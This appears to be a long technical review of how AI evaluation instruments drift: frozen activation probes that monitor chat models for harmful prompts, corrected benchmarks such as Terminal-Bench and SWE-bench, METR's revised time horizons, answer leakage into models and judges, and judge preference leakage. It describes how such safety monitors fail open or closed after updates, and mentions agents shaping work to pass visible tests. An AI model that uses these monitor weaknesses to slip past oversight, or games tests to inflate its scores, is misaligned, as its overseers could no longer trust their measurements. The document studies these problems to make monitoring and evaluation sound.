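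It is hard to say how common such failures are. In the study's first phase, eight of the nine cells failed closed. Most of the updates in that phase turned a base model into a chat model, Shire and Kim chose them without a written rule, and both models received raw text. In the second phase, Shire and Kim chose updates by a rule fixed in advance, mostly tested chat models, and gave those models their usual chat format. Two of the nine cells in that phase failed closed and one failed open. The kind of update and the input format changed together, so the study cannot show which made the difference. Shire and Kim also set the limits of half and double after seeing the first scores.

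The type of fine-tuning seems to matter more than the amount. In a separate experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B either on general instructions or on examples of safe behaviour. The false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target after 25 steps of general training and 21 times its target after 25 steps of safety training. Training for longer didn't make this worse. Shire and Kim suspect that safety training moves the activations of benign prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. Each result comes from a single training run, but the finding is a concern for anyone who fine-tunes a model for safety and monitors it with an old probe.

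Changing the hardware, by contrast, had hardly any effect. On a different type of GPU, activations differed slightly at 16 of the 17 layers tested, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value.

### Checking the false-positive rate without new labels

A team that has kept the benign prompts it used to set the threshold can run them through the updated model and look at their scores. It already knows that the prompts are benign, so it needs no new labels. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check uses only the average and standard deviation of these scores, which are μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it:

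G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

G is the estimated false-positive rate after the update divided by the estimated rate before it. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example with the shift of 0.5, G is about 3.4, so the check raises an alarm.

The formula includes the standard deviation because updates change the spread of scores as well as their average. In the second phase, the false-positive rate changed clearly in 22 combinations of update and layer. The shift in the average alone explained the change to within a factor of 1.5 in nine of them. Including the change in spread raised that to 17.

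Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase. "Damaged" means the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged probes flagged | Undamaged probes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's limits on AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting flagged benign prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

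The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for any difference between two distributions, so it raises many alarms about changes that don't affect the threshold. Counting the stored prompts that the probe flags works about as well as estimating the rate from the average and standard deviation of the scores, and it doesn't assume that the scores follow a normal distribution. The estimate may still help a team with few stored prompts, because it uses every score. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% rate, the count depends on only about ten flagged prompts and has a standard error of about three.

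If the false-positive rate has moved, the team can reset the threshold to the value that flags 1% of the stored prompts on the new model. In the example, T rises from 2.326 to 2.826, and detection returns from 57% to 37%. In the nine first-phase cells, resetting the threshold brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The new threshold can't undo any real loss in the probe's ability to separate the classes, so the team should also report the new detection rate.

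Using live traffic instead of stored prompts to choose a threshold that flags the same share as before the update keeps that share constant even if users send more harmful prompts. Shire and Kim simulated a rise in harmful traffic from 1% to 5% during an update. This method raised the threshold, and the probes then caught only 21–32% of harmful prompts.

Even after realignment, a probe's threshold still needs to be checked. Shire and Kim realigned the probes in 27 cases, and every probe's AUROC remained good by Duan's criteria. But the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases when the map was fitted by penalised least squares, and in 13 when the map was limited to rotations and reflections. A map that reproduces most activations well can apparently still misplace the highest-scoring 1% of benign prompts, which determine the false-positive rate.

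### When activations rotate

The results in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) look much more reassuring. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to the developer's chat version of each model and to a reasoning model made from it by distillation. Distillation here meant fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1.

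Tsatsos measured how far the representation had moved by drawing a line in each model from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. This line rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between the base model and its successors. AUROC nevertheless changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words. Tsatsos trained and tested on different kinds of XSTest prompt. On a second set, OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

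A probe can still work after the activations rotate because its score changes only when they move along its weight vector w. If w = (2, −1), for example, moving the activations from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.5) changes the score by 2 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0. An update can therefore move activations a long way at right angles to w without changing the score.

Even a rotation that does affect the probe may lower its AUROC only slightly. If the activations for the two classes form round, equally spread clouds, a rotation by θ leaves the old probe with a fraction cos θ of the separation between them, or 82% at 35 degrees. If a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.93, the old one would then have 0.89. The distilled models kept 88–98% of the separation, more than this estimate. Directions unrelated to safety, such as one for prompt length, rotated by similar amounts under distillation. The angle is thus a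 poor guide to whether a probe still works.

Tsatsos also found that, at their default threshold of zero, the probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmful-sounding but benign prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models. The default threshold was not set for any particular false-positive rate, so these figures aren't comparable with Shire and Kim's 1% target. In both studies, though, the ranking held up while the share of benign prompts flagged increased.

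### Probes designed for reuse

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to make probes less sensitive to a change of model. They chose several hundred reference texts, which they call anchors. An anchor set usually has human labels for detecting drift, but these texts have none. They described each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the reference texts. With 300 reference texts, the probe's input is a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model.

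They repeated part of Duan's experiment by fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests. Standard probes lost 8.0–9.8 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) on the smaller model and 4.8–8.1 on the larger one. Anchored probes that combined six layers lost 3.3–4.2 points on the smaller model and 0.1–1.2 on the larger. Combining layers may explain much of this gain, since anchored probes that read only one layer did worse than standard probes on the larger model, losing 6.5–13.0 points.

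Anchored probes can also transfer between unrelated models, which standard probes generally cannot. When Bakker and Louizos picked the most reliable source model for each target, the probes kept on average at least 85% of their AUROC's margin above chance (0.5). At that rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would still score at least 0.84 after transfer. Detection at a fixed false-positive rate dropped more. On one safety task, AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.890, while the share of positives caught at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 99.5% to 76.0%.

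Some transfers failed. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 52.4 on GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 78.7, so the model held the information in a form that the other probes could not use. An anchored probe is also a different instrument from a standard one. A team has to adopt it at the start of a study, because converting a frozen standard probe requires retraining it.

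### Separating a stale probe from a changed model

If a frozen probe does worse after an update, either the probe no longer fits the activations or the model no longer represents the distinction as clearly. Refitting the probe can help separate these explanations. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compared frozen and refitted probes while a version of Olmo-3-7B went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Each test prompt listed several names with a task for each, followed by filler text and a question about one name. The probe had to identify the task listed for that name from the model's activations.

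The accuracy of a frozen probe, trained before the reinforcement learning, fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell from the same starting point to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the frozen probe's loss (0.078 of 0.150). Someone with only the frozen probe might have concluded that the model had lost track of the tasks much more than the refitted probes suggest.

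The remaining loss of 0.072 does not measure how much information the model lost, because the model may hold the same information in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or the refitted probe may have needed more training examples. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore warn against dividing the loss into a part due to rotation and a part due to lost information. Their comparison covers a single training run, so refitting might recover a different amount elsewhere, as it did in Duan's experiments.

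### Why the studies seem to disagree

Shire and Kim found that ranking, as measured by AUROC, barely changed, and so did Tsatsos. It is harder to explain why Duan found big drops in AUROC in more than 40% of fine-tuned cells when Shire and Kim found none in 18.

The choice of layer is one likely reason for the difference between the studies. Duan tested six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim took their main results from the layer that worked best on the old model. At other layers, they saw AUROC fall by up to 0.106. Which prompt tokens the probe reads could also matter. Duan's probes read only the last token, while Shire and Kim averaged over many. When Shire and Kim switched to the last position in the second phase, one AUROC fell by 0.048, just short of a big drop, and three cells changed between failing closed, failing open and staying within the limits. But the switch also changed the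 chosen layers, so it does not isolate the effect of token position. The tasks differed too, and Duan's included personal information, for which the probes were fragile. Shire and Kim say that the difference between the studies remains unexplained.

A probe for harmful prompts at a well-chosen layer will therefore probably keep its ranking through many ordinary updates, but this may not hold for other tasks or layers. The same threshold may also produce different error rates after an update, so anyone who compares two versions of a model with a frozen probe should run the same labelled prompts through both and report the false-positive and true-positive rates at the old threshold. If these rates have changed but AUROC has not fallen, resetting the threshold is enough. If AUROC has fallen too, a realigned or refitted probe may work better, but its results should start a new series.

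### Text classifiers with new categories

A text classifier avoids these problems because it doesn't read the monitored model's activations. If its own files stay fixed, it will classify the same text the same way after the monitored model changes. However, its developer may release a new version that uses different categories.

Llama Guard is a language model from Meta that sorts prompts and responses into hazard categories. Shire and Kim left its successive releases out of their main comparison because the categories changed between them. Suppose one release has a category for all criminal advice, and the next splits it into violent and non-violent crime and drops some minor offences. The number of texts flagged for crime could then fall solely because of the new definitions. Resetting a threshold can't correct this, because the two versions define crime differently. The team would have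 to run the old classifier on the new texts or have people label a sample under both sets of categories.

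## Should a benchmark with known errors be corrected or left alone?

Correcting a wrong reference answer in a benchmark keeps the score true to what it is supposed to measure, but makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. If 30 models have already taken the benchmark, their scores come from a different version of the instrument than any score computed after the correction. Leaving the error in place avoids this problem, but every model that answers the question correctly will keep losing a point for it.

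An owner can get most of the benefits of both correcting a benchmark and leaving it alone by releasing the correction as a new version, keeping the old version available and working out new scores for the old models. The work this takes depends on what changed, and some old models may no longer exist. Few owners have done this. According to Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*, benchmark builders don't like pointing out flaws in their own benchmarks because they want AI companies to adopt them, and users don't want the expense and confusion of several versions.

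### Do errors affect all models equally?

Errors do little harm to comparisons if they cost every model the same share of its score. Suppose that faults make a fraction e of the items impossible to pass, and that a model would pass a fraction a of sound items. If the faulty items are otherwise typical, the model scores

(1 − e)·a

If 5% of a benchmark's items have errors that make every model fail them, models that would pass 50% and 60% of the sound items score 47.5% and 57%. The models are still in the right order, so the benchmark's owner could reasonably leave the errors in.

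Errors in a benchmark matter more when models are better. If 5% of items are faulty and a model fails all of them but passes 98% of the sound items, it scores 93.1%, and the faulty items account for 5 of the 6.9 points it loses. Someone examining its failures to find out what it can't do would mostly be looking at errors in the benchmark.

Real errors also affect some models more than others, as a revision of Terminal-Bench showed. This benchmark tests AI agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer. Before the release of version 2.0, people and language models reviewed its 89 tasks and tried to cheat the tests. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, still found 28 that needed repair, and released the repaired benchmark as version 2.1. In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests did not match. In 12, outside software or web pages had changed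 since the release, and in eight, the limits on memory, time or other resources were too tight. Some tasks had more than one fault.

They ran 19 agents, each a model combined with software that lets it act, on both versions. These are the pass rates across all agents for six of the repaired tasks:

| Task | What the repair changed | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
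| caffe-cifar-10 | Instructions, environment, tests, resource limits | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| sam-cell-seg | Instructions, tests | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| gpt2-codegolf | Memory limit | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| query-optimize | Instructions, time limit | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| overfull-hbox | Reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

Pass rates rose on 17 of the 28 tasks, fell on ten and stayed the same on one. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Across all 28 tasks, the average pass rate rose by 13.5 points, which adds about four points to the score on the whole benchmark if pass rates on the other 61 tasks don't change. Some of the old passes were undeserved. In overfull-hbox, a faulty build had left the tests with no correct result to compare against, so they accepted work that the repaired tests reject.

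The ranking of the agents changed little between the two versions. The Spearman correlation was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. Some of that movement may come from rerunning the agents. But the scores changed unevenly. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's own agent software, gained 12 points, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Buchanan and colleagues explain that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents failed them whether or not they were broken. The old version therefore showed which agents were broadly better, but it understated the accuracy of the best ones and could mislead anyone comparing agents with similar scores.

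The benchmark would have changed even if no one had edited it, because 12 of its tasks depended on outside software or web pages. Scores from the month of release and from six months later came from different instruments under the same version number.

People can correct the same benchmark fault in different ways. The AI company Z.ai had already published a corrected edition of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Where instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai rewrote the instructions to state what the tests check. Version 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because stating what the tests check gives the agent part of the answer. Both repairs are defensible, but they produce tasks of different difficulty. Finding the faults also took judgement. The AI auditors that Buchanan and colleagues used flagged 20 of the 28 tasks that the maintainers repaired and another 15 that they left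 alone, for a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%.

### Errors that nobody has noticed

A benchmark's owner can only weigh up errors that someone has found. Freezing the benchmark also preserves unknown errors, which repeating the experiment may not reveal. In the case that led Xu and Chen to study the problem, repeating the experiment had missed another problem besides the leaked reference answers. An automated search for better ways to run a small language model started from a setting that allowed 64 tokens for the model's reasoning and answer combined. The search then found a "rescue" that raised the score by asking again, with reasoning switched off, whenever the first reply used nearly all its tokens.

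A later test on 556 fresh questions showed that the gain came from the rescue making the model's answers readable, which is no evidence that it made them better. The starting setting had produced no readable answers because the model always ran out of tokens, and the scorer counted unreadable answers as wrong. Switching reasoning off from the start was about as accurate as the rescue and used less than half the tokens.

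Replication missed this because it compares two scores that may share the same distortion. A measured score is t + d, where t is the score a sound instrument would give and d is the distortion caused by a fault. The first experiment measures t₁ + d₁ and the replication measures t₂ + d₂. If the new questions resemble the old ones, t₁ and t₂ are about equal, so matching results show only that d₁ and d₂ are about equal too, not that either is zero.

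Xu and Chen report nine cases in which an inserted fault distorted the result again on new questions. The two most informative involved a fallback rule that supplied wrong reference answers for one task. With one model, the rule lowered measured accuracy by 14.5 points on the first sample and by 14.8 points on the second, from 63.5% to 48.7%. A team that saw similar figures twice would have had little reason to doubt them.

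Results for the leaked reference answers were inconclusive with all four models. With Intern-S1-mini, for example, the leak raised accuracy by 14 points on the first sample and 16 on the second, but the samples were too small to rule out a difference of more than five points between the two increases. Some of the inconclusive cases may therefore have survived replication too, so the figure of 9 in 20 is not the share of faults that survive it in general.

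Xu and Chen also tried five kinds of check on 16 combinations of fault and model. They counted a fault as detected if the check flagged the faulty set-up but not its sound counterpart.

| Check | Faults detected, of 16 | Sound set-ups with a false alarm, of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the experiment on new questions | 5 | 1 |
| Compare each request's token count with the expected count | 3 | 0 |
| Compare scores with trivial baselines, such as always giving the same answer | 6 | 3 |
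| Try simple settings that the search had skipped | 3 | 6 |
| Read the inputs | 0 | 7 |

Reading the inputs looks useless here only because one of its five rules raised an alarm every time. The other four raised alarms on nine of the faulty combinations and on none of the sound set-ups. The token count detected the leaked answers with all three models but detected no other fault. Xu and Chen designed the checks with these faults in mind, so the detection rates overstate how well the checks work, but the false alarms are informative. A team would do well to use several checks and to try each on a set-up it believes is sound.

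Unlike replication, most of these checks compare the instrument with something known in advance, such as the length of the intended request. The Terminal-Bench team checks its tasks the same way. A reference solution must get full marks, an agent that does nothing must get no marks, and an agent told to cheat must fail.

### Two ways of numbering versions

Once an owner decides to correct a benchmark, the version number should tell users which scores they can still compare. Inspect Evals, a library of more than 200 evaluation tasks for UK AISI's Inspect software, gives each task a label of the form N-X, such as 3-D. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* sets out the rules:

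- The number N goes up if a change could make the same model's results non-comparable. Examples are changes to the dataset, the prompt or the scoring, changes to parameters that influence the model, and bug fixes that affect results.
- The letter X goes up if a change could break the commands that people use to run the task. Renaming an option from `max_toks` to `max_tokens` breaks old commands. Adding an option also counts, because commands that use it fail on older versions.
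- New tasks start at 1-A. N and X change independently and never go back, so a scoring fix turns 1-C into 2-C, and a scoring fix with a renamed option turns it into 2-D. Neither produces 2-A.
- Every new version needs an entry in a changelog. Tasks that belong to the same evaluation share a changelog and change version together.

Scores from versions with the same number, such as 3-A and 3-B, are comparable, while scores from versions with different numbers, such as 3-B and 4-B, may not be. In February 2026, for example, MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, went from version 3-A to 4-B. The update raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes and let users set the processor and memory limits. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns that someone who tested GPT-4o before the update and GPT-5 after it might credit the newer model with a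 gain that came from the extra time. To avoid this, the user can either run the old model on the new version or install the old version and run the new model on that. The first option is better if the old version had a serious fault, but it is possible only if the old model is still available.

A higher N means only that comparing scores across the two versions is unsafe. In an example from Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*, GPT-4o's result was above the median in 59.1% of competitions on version 4-B and 45.5% on 3-A. The page attributes the gap to the longer time limit, but each figure has a standard error of more than ten points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

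Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, uses three-part version numbers based on how much of the old data remains usable. A trial is one agent's attempt at one task, and Harbor calls the grader the verifier.

| Version change | What changed in the task | What happens to old trials |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 | Nothing that meaningfully affects scores | Reuse the old result |
| Minor, 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 | The verifier, if it runs separately from the agent | Regrade the saved work |
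| Major, 1.0.0 to 2.0.0 | The agent's environment, to a significant extent | Rerun the agent |

The benchmark's version change matches the largest change among its tasks, so a major change to one task makes the whole release a major version. Each leaderboard belongs to one version of the benchmark.

Harbor's version numbers describe how much work an update requires. Like the International Network's labels, they do not show its effect on scores. The repair of polyglot-c-py changed only the tests, so it could count as minor, yet it raised the pass rate by 75 points. The larger memory limit for gpt2-codegolf would probably count as major, but the pass rate rose by only three points. Calling a change a patch also depends on the maintainers' belief that scores won't change, which they can check with little effort by regrading some saved work.

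### Updating a leaderboard of 100 tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a leaderboard of 20 models, each of which has tried every task five times. That makes 10,000 trials. The new version leaves 90 tasks unchanged, gives seven a new verifier and gives three a new environment. The last two columns show how many tasks one of the models solved in one round of attempts, before and after the update:

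| Tasks | Change | Old trials | What to do | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | None | 9,000 | Reuse | 54 | 54 |
| 7 | New verifier | 700 | Regrade | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | New environment | 300 | Rerun | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | | 10,000 | | 57 | 61 |

The owner needs 300 new agent runs instead of 10,000. The model's score rises from 57% to 61%. Three of the four points come entirely from the new verifiers, because they marked exactly the same work as the old ones. The fourth point is harder to interpret because it comes from the three tasks the agent did again, and it might have solved one more of them by luck even if nothing had changed.

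If the provider has retired the model, nobody can rerun it on the last three tasks. The owner can still report the model's score on the other 97, which is 59/97, or 60.8%, and compare it with newer models' scores on the same 97 tasks. Using the old results for the three tasks without saying so would be a mistake.

Real revisions may need more reruns. Of the 28 tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.1, 17 had changes to their instructions, environment or resource limits, any of which can affect what an agent does. The other 11 had changes only to their tests or reference solutions. Even so, those 17 tasks are only 19% of the benchmark.

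### When regrading is invalid

Regrading works only if the saved record contains everything the new verifier needs to examine. Harbor's *Regrade* lists the cases the software rejects. It can't regrade with a verifier that inspects the agent's live environment, because that environment no longer exists. If all seven new verifiers in the example worked that way, the owner would have to rerun 1,000 trials instead of 300. Harbor also rejects unfinished trials, multi-step trials, and trials that failed to save a file the new verifier needs. The old verifier can be of any type, so Harbor accepts a trial originally graded in the live environment as long as it saved all the necessary files.

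When Harbor regrades an old trial, it leaves that trial unchanged and writes the new result to a separate folder with a record of the trial it came from. Its documentation describes a regrade as a prediction of what the result would have been on the new task. The prediction can be wrong even if every file is in place, because the agent might have behaved differently on that task.

Some corrections require rerunning the agents because regrading their old work isn't enough. In version 2.0, the tests for query-optimize required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, but this rule wasn't in the instructions. Version 2.1 adds it. If the old work were regraded, agents that changed the file would still fail for breaking a rule they had never seen, and only a rerun can show whether they would have followed it. A rerun is also needed if an agent could run the old tests while it worked, because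 it may have shaped its solution to pass them.

Extending a time limit also requires a rerun, because saved work can't show what an agent would have done with more time. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of all failed trials ended at the time limit. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's agent software than in the benchmark's standard software, but most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues extended the limit up to 32-fold.

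### METR's revised time horizons

In January 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, revised the set of tasks it uses to measure time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the revision, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Many of the removed or updated tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy to cheat on. METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect.

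| Model | Old horizon, minutes | New horizon, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

All of these new figures except GPT-4 1106's lie within the old confidence intervals. But the estimates fell for the early models and rose for the recent ones, so the trend became steeper. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as GPT-4 0314's on the old tasks and 91 times as long on the new ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The two estimates use slightly different sets of models, but the models themselves had not changed.

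*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, presented the faster estimates of AI progress as the most relevant news from the revision. The old tasks had already shown some of this acceleration, with a doubling time of 109 days since 2024 compared with 196 days for the whole period. With the new version, the estimate since 2024 fell further, to 89 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, but considers them enough of an improvement to justify a small change in what the horizon measures.

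METR also tested the tasks and the software separately, which few benchmark owners do. These are o3's horizons in minutes:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect | 78 | 119 |

The new tasks lengthened o3's horizon under both kinds of software, so the rise in its published figure is mainly due to them. The cause of GPT-4o's drop is less clear. Its horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old tasks and Vivaria, about six minutes when only the tasks or only the software changed, and five minutes when both changed. The combined drop was therefore smaller than the sum of the two separate drops. All of these figures have wide margins of error.

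The revision improved precision. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the duration of the others. It also re-estimated scores for only 14 of the 33 models with old scores, partly because some of the models were no longer available.

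A second correction, in March 2026, affected only the analysis code. METR finds each horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the code contained a penalty that made these curves too shallow. Removing it shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and METR could recompute them without running any model again. The January figures above predate this correction, so two figures labelled Time Horizon 1.1 may not be comparable. METR logs the change on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which still shows the original series. METR also warns there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so it will need more long tasks to keep measuring the best models.

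### Retiring a benchmark

Sometimes it makes more sense to stop using a benchmark than to correct it again. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix problems in real software. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Removing faulty items is the easiest correction, because anyone with the old results can recompute the average over the items that remain. But OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that a later audit of 138 of the problems still found faults. The audit covered problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved, so it was well suited to finding tests that reject correct work but not tests that accept bad work.

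OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark for flaws too. Moving to a new benchmark therefore gives up comparisons with old scores and may not remove errors.

A corrected version may also be useful only briefly. Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 on 6 May. By 1 October, the top model on the leaderboard in *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), published by the model-testing company Vals AI, had reached 87.64%, with the runner-up less than half a point behind. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models. An owner who expects models to outgrow a benchmark within months may reasonably fix only the errors that can be corrected by regrading old trials, and spend the rest of the budget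 on new tasks.

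## How can an unchanged instrument lose its validity?

An instrument can lose validity even if it contains no errors and nobody edits it. A frozen benchmark stops measuring skill once the models under test have learned its answers. A frozen judge can become a worse grader when other models learn to write like it, or when they produce answers unlike any in its training data. Hashes and version pins don't detect these problems, because the instrument stays the same and only the meaning of its scores changes.

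Contamination can occur when the tested model has trained on the items, or when the judge has trained on the items or their reference answers. It can also occur when the judge is related to the model it grades, or when a probe's training examples reappear in its test set.

### Models that have seen the answers

Suppose a share c of a benchmark's items has leaked. If a model passes a fraction a of the items it hasn't seen and a fraction m of the leaked ones, it scores

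(1 − c)·a + c·m

If 10% of the items have leaked and the model has memorised them all, a model that would otherwise score 50% gets 55%, and one that would otherwise score 80% gets 82%. Weaker models gain more, so leaks make models look more alike. If only one of two equally good models has seen the items, the whole difference between their scores is spurious.

OpenAI, for example, stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same, citing leaked answers and faulty tests (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Each task uses a bug report from a public Python project whose programmers have already fixed the bug, so the original fix is online.

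OpenAI first noticed the leaks when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the detail that Django, the project being tested, had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, while the best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 without relying on memorized information, but the effect of exposure could be as large as the progress people were trying to measure.

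OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details GPT-5 hadn't supplied itself. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. GPT-5.2 reproduced one task's fix exactly when given part of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and fix, including line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

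These examples prove that the models had been exposed to particular tasks, but they don't show how many points each model gained from it. The faulty tests probably made the gain larger. If a test rejects every solution that doesn't use a name the task never mentions, a model that remembers the name has a great advantage.

OpenAI used the same method on SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, and found fewer and milder leaks. No model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation because of errors in the benchmark. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that these errors affect about 30% of the tasks.

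### Judges that have seen the material

A judge may grade responses more accurately when it can answer the question correctly itself. A team that checks the judge against human labels on such questions may wrongly trust it as much on new ones.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained three open-weight models as judges to choose the correct response from a pair, using mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions with known answers. They then tested the judges on new responses to both training questions and new ones. Nearly all the judges were less accurate on the new questions. Since all the test responses were new, the judges cannot simply have memorised verdicts. They had probably learned something about the training questions themselves, such as the answers.

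Outsiders don't know what most hosted judges were trained on, so they have to look for signs of exposure in the judges' behaviour. Zhang and Yang asked judges whether they recognised the research proposals they were grading, and counted a yes only if a check of the title confirmed it. The newer Qwen judge recognised 29% of the proposals and the older one 12%. The check was necessary because Gemma 3 made unsupported claims 36% of the time.

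A judge can recognise a proposal without having trained on it. It may reconstruct the paper's title from the proposal's ideas, using general knowledge of the field, or it may have seen the title in another paper's reference list. A judge may also have trained on a proposal that it fails to recognise, since models can learn from texts they can't name.

It is also hard to tell whether recognition affected the scores. The gap between the two Qwen versions was 0.155 SD larger for recognised proposals than for the rest, but the recognised proposals were also older and rated higher by human reviewers. The difference shrank to 0.04 SD when both versions received the same facts about each proposal, and stayed at 0.16 SD when they received irrelevant facts. We would expect this if the newer version knew more about these papers, but a more direct comparison of the same proposals with and without the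 facts was inconclusive. Exposure can't explain most of Qwen's shift towards leniency, because the shift was still 0.29 SD on proposals from 2026, which postdate the models' training data, compared with 0.33 SD overall.

Sunkavalli tested whether the judges in the essay-marking study had memorised the essays. The English essays have been public since 2012, so the judges could easily have trained on them. Sunkavalli gave each judge the first 150 words of an essay, asked it to continue at temperature 0, and measured how much of the real continuation it reproduced in the same order. Some overlap is inevitable because essays on the same subject share phrases. To measure this, Sunkavalli repeated the test with synthetic essays generated after every judge's training had ended. Sunkavalli decided in advance to flag a judge if its overlap on the real essays was more than three standard deviations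 above its overlap on the synthetic ones.

The rule flagged none of the 22 combinations of judge and essay collection. Sunkavalli calls this kind of test a weak detector, because it can only find text that a judge has memorised nearly word for word. The audit didn't test whether a judge had learned the human scores, which would inflate its agreement with the human markers even if it couldn't recite the essays. The audit also couldn't include Claude Sonnet 4, because Amazon had already withdrawn it from its platform.

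### When the judge has taught the model

Many developers train new models on answers written by a stronger one. If evaluators then use the stronger model as a judge, it may favour the new models because they write the way it does. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this problem.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, were then trained on each set of answers. The three teacher models judged the trained copies in pairs on questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

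Let W₁₁ be the first student's win rate when its own teacher judges, W₁₂ its win rate when the other teacher judges, and M₁ the average of the two. W₂₂ and M₂ are the corresponding figures for the second student. The preference leakage score is

PLS = ½·[(W₁₁ − M₁)/M₁ + (W₂₂ − M₂)/M₂]

If two students are equally good and each wins 62% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other teacher is, the winner depends on the judge. The score in this case is (62 − 50)/50, or 24%.

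The score measures only how differently two judges treat the same students. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it averaged 23.6% with Mistral and 27.9% with Qwen. For the students of Llama and Gemini, it averaged 16.4% and 21.9%, and for the students of GPT-4o and Llama, −0.1% and 1.7%. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't prove that those two judges were fair, because the score would also be zero if both overrated both students equally.

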